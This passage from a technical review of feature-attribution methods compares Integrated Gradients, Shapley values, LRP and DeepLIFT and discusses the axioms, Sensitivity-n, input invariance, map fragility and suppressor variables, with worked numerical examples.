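- One combines Linearity, Completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity with proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to its input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for investors who put money into a common fund than for machine learning.
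- Another combines Completeness, Linearity and Sensitivity(b) with symmetric monotonicity. If one input always has at least as steep an effect as another, its attribution per unit of change must be at least as large. The proof covers smooth functions, and ReLU networks need either a modified form of this axiom or non-decreasing positivity as well.
- The last version, also for smooth functions, prescribes the attributions for products of powers and requires them to carry over to functions that such products approximate.

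The product $x_1^{100} x_2$ illustrates the last version. With a baseline of zero and both inputs at 2, the output is $2^{101}$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and $x_2$ a share of 1/101, in proportion to the exponents. Shapley values give each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the proportional division fairer, because $x_1$ enters the product a hundred times. But equal shares are also defensible, since setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

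"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" expresses doubt that there is a single best method. Anyone who chooses Integrated Gradients because of the paper's theorems has to accept the additional axioms, which are less obvious than the original ones.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The Shapley value, which SHAP approximates, also satisfies all six of the 2017 axioms. It averages over the paths that change one input at a time, whereas Integrated Gradients uses a path that changes all inputs together.

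That is why their results differ in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½).

Ancona and colleagues add an axiom of continuity, which separates Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value more sharply. It requires nearly identical images to receive nearly identical attributions. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for the inputs (1, 1.01) but (0, 1) for (1.01, 1), so a tiny change moves all the credit from one input to the other. The Shapley value gives (½, ½) for both.

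Ancona and colleagues claim that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy continuity, Completeness, Sensitivity(b), Symmetry and Linearity. This cannot be true for smooth networks, because Lundstrom and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is also continuous if the gradient changes gradually. For ReLU networks, though, the jump in the example is a disadvantage of Integrated Gradients.

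Shapley values have practical disadvantages. Calculating them exactly for $d$ inputs requires $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ differences in output, or about 10.5 million for 20 inputs. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes this formula and therefore uses Integrated Gradients to approximate the values. DeepSHAP saves time by estimating Shapley values layer by layer and combining them with the chain rule, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not generally hold for Shapley values. Calculating Shapley values also involves mixing pixels of the photograph with pixels of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures could produce artefacts because they look unlike any training image.

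The uniqueness of the Shapley value is also less useful than it appears. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) observe that people define the output with missing inputs in different ways and get very different results, which they think makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" for explanations. Some versions even give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two are always equal in the data and average zero. If we estimate a missing input from the other one, then at (1, 1) the estimated output is 1 given either input alone, so each receives ½. They recommend replacing missing inputs with fixed baseline values, which gives $x_2$ zero credit here.

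### What the axioms leave open

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" concludes that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method. This is too strong, since axioms rule out only the errors they describe. At (1, 3), for example, the symmetry axiom does not apply to $\min(x_1, x_2)$, because the inputs have different values. The rule that raises the smallest input first gives (0, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), and weighted averages of the two give every division in between. All of these methods satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms do not determine how to share the credit even in a network this small.

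Sundararajan and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, where it gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours. They investigated and found that the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, a fault they could confirm independently of the attributions. For photographs, they relied on their impression that Integrated Gradients maps reflected distinctive features better than Gradient × Input maps did. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test a year later, Integrated Gradients ranked pixels no better than a random order.

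A more basic objection is that attributions may not answer people's questions about a model's behaviour near a given input, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant or whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, no method that satisfies both Completeness and Linearity can guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. The result covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

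With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution as $F(x) - F(\bar{x})$, however the model behaves between the baseline and the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model returns $x$, while another rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both receive an attribution of 1, but increasing the input slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, as the sign of the gradient correctly indicates.

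Bilodeau and colleagues show that when a model has many inputs, any behaviour near the image can occur with any attribution. For any way the output might respond to one input within a certain distance of its present value, and for any number, some model has exactly that response and gives the input that number as its attribution under every complete and linear method. The construction changes the model only outside this neighbourhood, where the baseline still affects the attribution. It requires that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood and that the model class contains simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of sufficiently large ReLU networks does.

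They express the result in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

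A coin toss achieves ½ on both measures, so the attribution is not guaranteed to add any information. But a test based on the gradient can achieve 1 on both when the question is whether the output reacts to sufficiently small changes to an input.

In the example for Sensitivity(a), $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, which violates the axiom. But for someone who asks whether a small change in $x$ would alter the output, 0 is the right answer and the Integrated Gradients value of 1 is misleading. The axiom assumes that the user wants to know about the difference from the baseline.

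The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better for networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on images.

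The image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps than it may seem. Each test made a small change to a single pixel, and with even smaller changes the computer's precision was sometimes too low to register any difference in the output. People usually read a heatmap by region, such as a dog's face, and the experiments did not test that reading, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

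Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether changing those pixels changes the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Finding a practical method with such a guarantee for whole photographs was still an open problem.

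A more recent theorem concerns retraining rather than the choice of method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use different features. For instance, two neighbouring pixels may carry almost the same information, so one trained network may rely mainly on the left pixel and another on the right. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must then be wrong for one of them. The paper includes a computer-checked proof, but its detailed results concern decision trees and linear models. If the argument extends to image classifiers, different maps from two equally accurate networks need not indicate a fault in the saliency method.

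## Two further requirements of late 2017: Sensitivity-n and input invariance

Completeness constrains only the sum of all the attributions in an image, so a method can satisfy it and still misjudge every smaller group of pixels. It also doesn't constrain how the attributions change when the same image is stored in a different numerical encoding. Two studies from late 2017 added requirements to address these gaps. Ancona and colleagues asked whether the attributions of any group of pixels add up to the effect of removing that group. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) asked whether a map stays the same when the encoding shifts and the network compensates exactly. Both studies' results depend on what a pixel value of zero looks like.

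### Gradients with a replaced slope

Before testing anything, Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP's epsilon rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both gradients with one ingredient replaced. The ordinary derivative of a class score with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths through the network that connect the two. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes $f'(z)$ of the activation functions it passes through. The modified chain rule keeps the paths and the weights but puts another function $g(z)$ in place of each slope:

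$$\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_{ic}} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big)$$

$P_{ic}$ is the set of paths from input *i* to the score of class *c*. For DeepLIFT, $g$ is the ratio of differences given earlier. For LRP, $g$ is a unit's output divided by its total input, $f(z)/z$. The attribution is the modified derivative multiplied by the input or, for DeepLIFT, by the input's difference from the baseline.

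The proof for LRP works downwards from the output. Suppose the relevance of unit *j* equals its output $f(z_j)$ times some factor $M_j$. This holds at the top of the network, where the factor is 1. LRP gives the lower unit *i* the fraction $x_i w_{ij}/z_j$ of that relevance, so

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, f(z_j)\, M_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\, M_j$$

The relevance of unit *i* is again its activation times a factor. For each connection, the factor gains a weight and a ratio $f(z)/z$, just as the chain rule would add a weight and a slope. Repeating this step layer by layer extends the result to the pixels. We ignore the stabiliser ε here and let biases absorb part of the relevance.

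The table compares the three choices of $g$ for single units. Tanh and the sigmoid are S-shaped activation functions. At $z = 0$, tanh is 0 and the sigmoid is ½. The last column assumes that the unit's input is 0 when the network runs on the baseline.

| Unit | Slope (Gradient × Input) | $f(z)/z$ (LRP) | Ratio of differences (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $z = 2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh, $z = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
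| Sigmoid, $z = 0.1$ | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is also its slope. LRP therefore equals Gradient × Input in any network whose only activation function is the ReLU. LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, as the ReLU and tanh do. Every unit's input and output are then zero at the baseline, so the two methods use the same ratio.

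The sigmoid does not fit this pattern. Its output is about ½ near $z = 0$, so the ratio $f(z)/z$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU). A few pixels received nearly all the relevance.

In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients also agrees with the other three methods. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses the fact that multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies the score of such a network by the same number. The products of gradient and input therefore add up to the score. The gradient is also the same at every point between a zero baseline and the image, so averaging it along the path changes nothing. In ReLU networks,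 these four methods therefore disagree only because of the biases, provided they all use a baseline of zero. But biases can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret count the running averages in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, as implicit biases, and report that these are often much larger than the explicit ones.

DeepLIFT saves time by averaging the slope of each activation function separately, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the derivative of the whole network. DeepLIFT's shortcut fails when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues mention the function

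$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2. If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, it gives 2 to each input, for a total of 4. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. Such multiplications occur in LSTMs, a type of network for text, where some signals act as gates for others.

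Occluding single pixels fits the same description. Setting pixel *i* to zero lowers the score by $x_i$ times the average derivative as that pixel alone moves between zero and its current value. Integrated Gradients differs only in that it moves all the pixels together.

### The requirement for groups of pixels

Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion of single pixels on an image of a handwritten zero. The network was a classifier with sigmoid units for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which is good evidence for a zero, while occlusion did not. They then ran a deletion test, setting one pixel at a time to zero in the order each method ranked them. The network's score changed faster with occlusion's ranking at first, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients'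 ranking produced the larger change.

Their explanation is that each pixel in the middle matters little while its neighbours remain, but removing several together lowers the score. Occlusion correctly describes pixels one at a time, and Integrated Gradients better describes larger groups. Sensitivity-n makes the size of the group explicit. A method satisfies it for a given *n* if, for every set $A$ of *n* inputs,

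$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{A \to 0})$$

where $x_{A \to 0}$ is the image with the inputs in $A$ set to zero. If *n* is the total number of inputs, this is Completeness with a zero baseline, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. DeepLIFT also satisfies it if the network contains no multiplications. Occlusion of single pixels satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction.

No method can satisfy the requirement for every *n* if inputs interact. One example is the saturated network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, which Shrikumar and colleagues used to introduce DeepLIFT. At the input (1, 1), removing either input leaves the output at 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to add up to 1, and no pair of attributions can meet both requirements.

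Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they compared (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion) satisfy Sensitivity-n for all *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In a linear model, each attribution is the weight times the input, so the methods agree, and the attributions for any group of inputs sum to the change in output when that group is removed. To prove that the methods fail the test on non-linear models, they assume that any such model has two inputs whose separate effects do not add up to their joint effect.

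This assumption is slightly too strong. For example, with $S = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at the input (3, 1), removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 9, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 10. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (9, 1), so they satisfy the requirement for every *n* although the model is nonlinear. Gradient × Input gives (18, 2) and fails. The practical conclusion still holds, because the obstacle is interaction between inputs, which any useful image classifier has.

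### Measuring agreement at each group size

Since an exact match is out of reach, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method approaches it. For one image and one value of *n*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 random sets of *n* pixels, with every pixel equally likely.
2. For each set, add up the attributions of its pixels.
3. Set those pixels to zero, run the network again, and record the change in the class score.
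4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 changes.

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two quantities lie on a rising straight line. The researchers averaged the correlation over about 1,000 samples from each dataset and repeated the measurement for values of *n* from 1 to about 80 per cent of the inputs. On colour images they treated the three channels of a pixel as one feature.

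For MNIST they trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each in four versions with different activation functions, and each of the eight classified at least 97.9 per cent of the test images correctly. They added a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 80.5 per cent, and Inception v3, a large network for ImageNet photographs. Two more networks, a shallow one and an LSTM, judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, and both had an accuracy of 87.3 per cent.

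Occlusion of single pixels had the highest correlation for small groups, as its construction suggests, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did better on large groups. Occlusion is therefore the better choice for finding the few most important pixels, if its running time is acceptable. In some networks, such as the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, Gradient × Input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did.

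Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had nearly the same curves on most networks, which supports using DeepLIFT as a faster substitute. They differed on the LSTM, where multiplications make DeepLIFT unreliable. On the shallow network for film reviews, the curves for all methods coincided, with nearly the maximum correlation at almost every group size. Each word apparently contributes separately to this network's output, regardless of context, so the network behaves almost linearly.

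On Inception v3, the network most relevant to photographs, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score. Ancona and colleagues connect this with noise in the heatmaps, where positive and negative values alternate over short distances. On the smaller networks, correlations were close to 1 for at least some group sizes, which indicated that signed attributions can identify evidence against a class. A method that looks accurate on MNIST may therefore be much less accurate on a large network.

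The measurement is less strict than the requirement, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the attributions. Random sets of pixels are also scattered over the image, so removing them rarely removes a whole wheel or face, and a network can often compensate for the gaps. A high score on this test doesn't establish that a map describes the parts of an object correctly.

Ancona and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1, and on MNIST the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1. Setting a pixel to zero therefore turns it mid-grey, whether it is in the background or the digit. In the example of the handwritten zero, if the background had been 0, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would have given every pixel in the empty middle an attribution of exactly 0.

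Ancona and colleagues defend the usual baseline of zero, which Gradient × Input and LRP use implicitly. In a network with no biases and activation functions that pass through the origin, an input of all zeros gives every class a score of zero. With biases, the scores are often still close to zero. They conclude that zero is a reasonable but arbitrary choice. They also point out that any baseline value can occur in a real image, so the network cannot distinguish a missing pixel from one that has that value.

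### Input invariance

Kindermans and colleagues turned this arbitrariness into a test. Researchers routinely shift pixel values before training, and a network can adapt to such a shift without any change in what it computes. Consider a unit in the first layer with weights $w$, bias $b_1$ and total input $z = w^T x + b_1$. Add a constant vector $m$ to every image, so that $x$ becomes $x + m$, and change the bias to

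$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

The total input of the unit then stays the same:

$$w^T(x + m) + b_2 = w^T x + w^T m + b_1 - w^T m = w^T x + b_1$$

If every unit in the first layer receives this correction, all later layers get the same values as before. The two networks have the same weights, and their outputs and gradients match for corresponding images. Input invariance requires their saliency maps to match too. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the two networks compute different functions and generally return different scores for the same array of numbers.

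Gradient × Input can fail input invariance even with a single unit. Suppose the weight is 2, the bias is 0 and the input is 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A shift of −1 changes the input to −0.5, and the correction raises the bias to 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2. The output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1, and the gradient is still 2. But Gradient × Input changes from 0.5 × 2 = 1 to −0.5 × 2 = −1, so the input now counts as evidence against the output instead of for it.

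Kindermans and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST images with values from 0 to 1. They then shifted the values by −1, to the range from −1 to 0, and made a second network by correcting the first one's biases for the shift. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. The researchers compared the two networks' maps for corresponding images by eye.

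They also tried two shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. One added a checkerboard pattern to every image. For the other they chose a hand-drawn cat as the map they wanted Gradient × Input to produce for one particular digit, and solved for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial S_c / \partial x} - x$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the desired map, and the division applies pixel by pixel. If a black pixel has the value 0 and a derivative of 2, and the desired attribution there, taken from the cat, is 0.4, the shift is 0.2. After the shift, the pixel times its derivative is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. They limited the shift to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible, since the map would otherwise have shown only the cat.

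| Method | Shift of −1 everywhere | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Same map | Same map |
| Guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map | Same map |
| PatternNet | Same map | Same map | Same map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Different map | Different map | Different map |
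| LRP | Different map | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient × Input | Different map | Different map | Different map |

The published pictures for the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet cover only the shift of −1, and the other entries for these methods follow from the derivation. All three maps depend on weights, patterns and activations that a constant shift does not change. PatternAttribution passed because adding a constant to the data does not change the covariances used to compute its patterns. SmoothGrad passed or failed together with the method whose maps it averaged.

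Integrated Gradients with a black baseline passed the test with the uniform shift because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. The shift lowered that value from 0 to −1, so the baseline moved with the images. The method failed with the checkerboard because the baseline still had the same value at every pixel, whereas a black image in the new encoding contains the checkerboard. The difference between image and baseline therefore included the pattern, which appeared in the map.

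Cancelling the pixel-by-pixel shifts requires a fully connected first layer, where each unit has its own bias and its own weight for every pixel. In an ordinary convolutional layer, a filter uses the same bias at every position, so the bias cannot cancel a shift that varies between pixels. A uniform shift is easier to cancel, although if the images are padded with zeros, the padding must change to match. The cat is therefore a demonstration of principle, and Kindermans and colleagues note that anyone looking at the map would notice it. They worry more about audio and language, where people can't check a map so easily.

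### Whether the baseline should move

An obvious objection is that the test changes what a zero baseline represents as well as the encoding. In the original MNIST encoding, 0 is the black of the background, but after the shift of −1 it is the white of the pen stroke. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline therefore compares the digit with a black image in one network and a white image in the other, and there is no reason to expect the same map from both comparisons.

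The single unit from before shows what happens when the baseline moves too:

| | Original encoding | Shifted, baseline still 0 | Shifted, baseline moved to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attribution by Integrated Gradients | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The attribution of −1 is correct for a baseline of 0 in the new encoding, because the output is 1 lower than at that baseline. Moving the baseline restores the original comparison and the original attribution.

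This works for every constant shift, including the checkerboard and the cat. The shifted network $F_2$ satisfies $F_2(u + m) = F_1(u)$ for any image $u$. If the baseline changes from $\bar{x}$ to $\bar{x} + m$, each point on the path moves by $m$, and the gradient of $F_2$ there equals the gradient of $F_1$ at the original point. The difference between image and baseline also stays the same, so the attributions are identical. The affine scale invariance axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used in 2023 includes this requirement.

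Tan (2022) makes a similar reply in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, and considers it unfair to let the black baseline adapt to the shift while the zero baseline stays fixed. Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5, and moving the zero baseline by the same amount left the map unchanged. With a cross-shaped shift, however, Tan reports that the map changed even though the baseline moved too, and concludes that such a shift creates an entirely new model.

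That conclusion conflicts with the algebra, which holds for a cross-shaped shift as well as a uniform one. If the biases cancel the shift exactly, the maps must agree apart from numerical error. Tan supports the conclusion with curves of the network's uncertainty for images of a single grey value. These curves keep their shape under a uniform shift but not under a cross-shaped one. However, a plain grey image in the old encoding corresponds to an image with a cross in the new one, so curves for plain images cannot show whether the path still exists. The mismatch in the maps probably has another cause, such as an incomplete correction of the network.

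Tan also proposes using as a baseline the input for which the network's class probabilities are most evenly spread. Because the network's outputs define this baseline, it moves with any shift in the input encoding that the network cancels, at least if only one input fits the definition and the search finds it. In Tan's deletion test, it did clearly better than a zero baseline on a fully connected MNIST network (an average score of 0.321 against 0.272) but slightly worse on a convolutional one (0.511 against 0.531). The test also uses the proposed baseline to replace deleted pixels, so the test may favour it.

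The objection holds for Integrated Gradients and any other method with an adjustable baseline. It is weaker for Gradient × Input and LRP, which always compare the image with zero. Their maps therefore depend on a preprocessing decision that someone may have made for reasons unrelated to explanation. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods would have passed if the data had first been normalised in a way that cancels the shift, but they regard this as a case-by-case remedy. Their result still matters in practice because a map from one of these methods is hard to interpret without knowing what image an input of zero represents.

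Sensitivity-n has the same weakness, because it defines removal as setting inputs to zero. In the single unit, removing the input changes the output from 1 to 0 in the original encoding and from 1 to 2 in the shifted encoding. The required attribution is therefore 1 in the original encoding and −1 in the shifted one. Gradient × Input gives these values, so it satisfies Sensitivity-1 in both encodings but fails input invariance. The two requirements are compatible only if the value that represents a missing pixel shifts with the encoding.

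Srinivas and Fleuret offer another way to see the shift, by giving credit to biases as well as inputs. For a ReLU network,

$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_k}$$

where the second sum runs over all the biases $b_k$. In the single unit, the input gets 1 and the bias gets 0 before the shift. Afterwards the input gets −1 and the bias gets 2. The total is 1 both times, so the shift has only transferred credit between input and bias, and a map of the pixels leaves out the bias.

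They also prove that no saliency map can generally satisfy both completeness and what they call weak dependence. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and weak dependence requires the map to be constant within each region. Their version of completeness requires only that the score can be calculated from the map and the image. But a linear function of *D* inputs has *D* weights and a constant, one more number than a map can contain. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so its map can change within a region where the gradient does not.

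Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence and suggest that the failures Kindermans and colleagues found may be unavoidable. That goes too far for constant shifts, because Integrated Gradients with a moving baseline satisfies completeness and still gives the same map after every shift in the experiment.

### Small changes to the image

In the test of input invariance, the shift doesn't affect how the network processes the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for changes to the image that were too small for a person to notice but altered the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. In one photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the high scores from the truck to a cloud above it.

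Ghorbani and colleagues found that even random noise changed which pixels scored highest. They raised or lowered every pixel in 512 ImageNet photographs at random by 8 brightness levels. For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the visible change, because the noise mostly moved scores between nearby pixels and left the overall shape of the maps much as it was. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

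Such a result need not count against the method. A gradient map measures how the network reacts to small changes at one particular image, and after the alteration it correctly measures the reaction at a different image. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point and attribute the fragility to the network, whose gradient can change direction sharply between nearby images. The instability is still a problem for a doctor who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy, whether the method or the network causes it. But such a test cannot rank saliency methods unless it separates instability caused by the method from instability caused by the network.

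Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined this confusion in *Rethinking Robustness*. They trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three datasets, and applied an existing robustness measure that compares the map of an image with the maps of nearby training images. The methods' ranking depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was the least robust method for the network with 83.9 per cent accuracy but the fourth most robust for the one with 56.9 per cent. The existing measure partly reflected how well each network had learned its task.

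Their alternative compares maps only between images for which the network's score for the predicted class changes little. For each test image, they trained a separate network to generate such similar images. The new measure ranked the saliency methods in the same order for accurate and inaccurate networks. They wanted this stability, but it can have other causes. As defined, the measure is the plain distance between two maps, so halving all of a method's scores would make the method look twice as robust. A similar class score also doesn't guarantee that the network used the same evidence.

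Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is essentially the correlation from the Sensitivity-n test at one fixed group size. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were less robust and had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether robustness and fidelity trade off against each other. They can in an extreme case, since a map that is the same for every image is perfectly robust but explains none of them.

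## Data built so that the right answer is known, 2017 onward

From 2017 onward, several groups addressed the lack of ground truth by building artificial data in which they chose where to put the information about the class. A map that gives high scores to other pixels is wrong, provided the network relies on that information. The simplest example has only two inputs, and it led to a disagreement about what "important" means.

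### An input that only cancels noise

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued that a method for explaining deep networks should at least work for a linear model. In their example, a model must recover a number $y$ between −1 and 1 from two inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} y + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \epsilon$$

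The first term is the signal, and the second, which contains the random noise $\epsilon$, is the distractor. The input $x_1$ is $y + \epsilon$, and $x_2$ is $\epsilon$. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ gives exactly $y$, so the best weights are (1, −1).

Suppose that $y$ is 0.5 and the noise is 2. The inputs are then 2.5 and 2, and the methods give these results:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
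| Gradient, deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × Input, LRP, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | 2.5 | −2 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the last two methods give $x_2$ a score of zero. Their patterns depend on each input's covariance with $y$, which is zero for $x_2$ because the noise is independent of $y$. According to Kindermans and colleagues, none of the earlier methods for deep networks solved the example.

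The weights depend heavily on the noise. If the noise enters $x_2$ at half strength, the model has to subtract $2x_2$, so the best weights become (1, −2). The gradient then ranks $x_2$ first, although the signal is still entirely in $x_1$.

This problem does not arise if every input has its own independent noise of equal strength, because subtraction cannot cancel such noise. The smallest weights that recover the signal then have the same direction as the signal. The example therefore matters for photographs only if real networks also cancel shared noise.

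Kindermans and colleagues examined the neurons of VGG-16. They estimated the signal in each neuron's input, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output, with worse prediction indicating a better estimate. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights did hardly better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This supports their theory, although they had fitted the patterns to do well on this measure, using separate images for the final scores.

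They also ran a deletion test that replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with their average colour. The patterns that treat active and inactive ReLU units separately made the network's output fall fastest. A simpler linear pattern did worse than the weight-based estimate, even though it had captured the signal in the convolutional layers about as well as the best-performing patterns. Describing single neurons better did not guarantee a better ranking of pixels.

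### Does a suppressor count as important?

Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target on its own, but it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input. For example, part of a photograph's background may show the general lighting, which a network can use to correct the brightness of the object.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish between inputs that are important because the model uses them and inputs that are important because they are statistically related to the target. In their example, the model uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only $x_1$ is related to the target. They argue that a saliency method should mark only inputs related to the target.

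The main objection to maps that mark suppressors is that people misread them. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex is a suppressor. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor alters the model's output but has no effect on the target in the real world.

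However, the model does use the patient's sex. If the hospital records it incorrectly, the prediction may be wrong, and an engineer looking for the error would want the map to show this input. In the numerical example, setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from 0.5 to 2.5, so the Gradient × Input score of −2 is correct. An explanation that is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense should therefore include $x_2$, even though the doctor mistakes this information about the model for information about the disease.

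A method also cannot identify a suppressor from the model alone. Suppose the data instead have $x_1 = y/2 + \epsilon$ and $x_2 = -y/2 + \epsilon$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ still returns $y$, but both inputs now carry signal. A method that uses only the model and the input values 2.5 and 2 must give the same map for both datasets, so it cannot satisfy Wilming and colleagues' criterion on both.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from formulas for a classifier with two inputs. Several popular methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score when the inputs were correlated. The methods that gave it exactly zero also used the distribution of the data. These included the covariance pattern and a form of the Shapley value based on how well each set of inputs predicts the target.

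### Suppressors in artificial images

Wilming and colleagues extended the example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, and its sign depends on the class. The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength varies randomly from image to image. The signal and distractor overlap in the upper left, so a classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. Every pixel also receives correlated noise.

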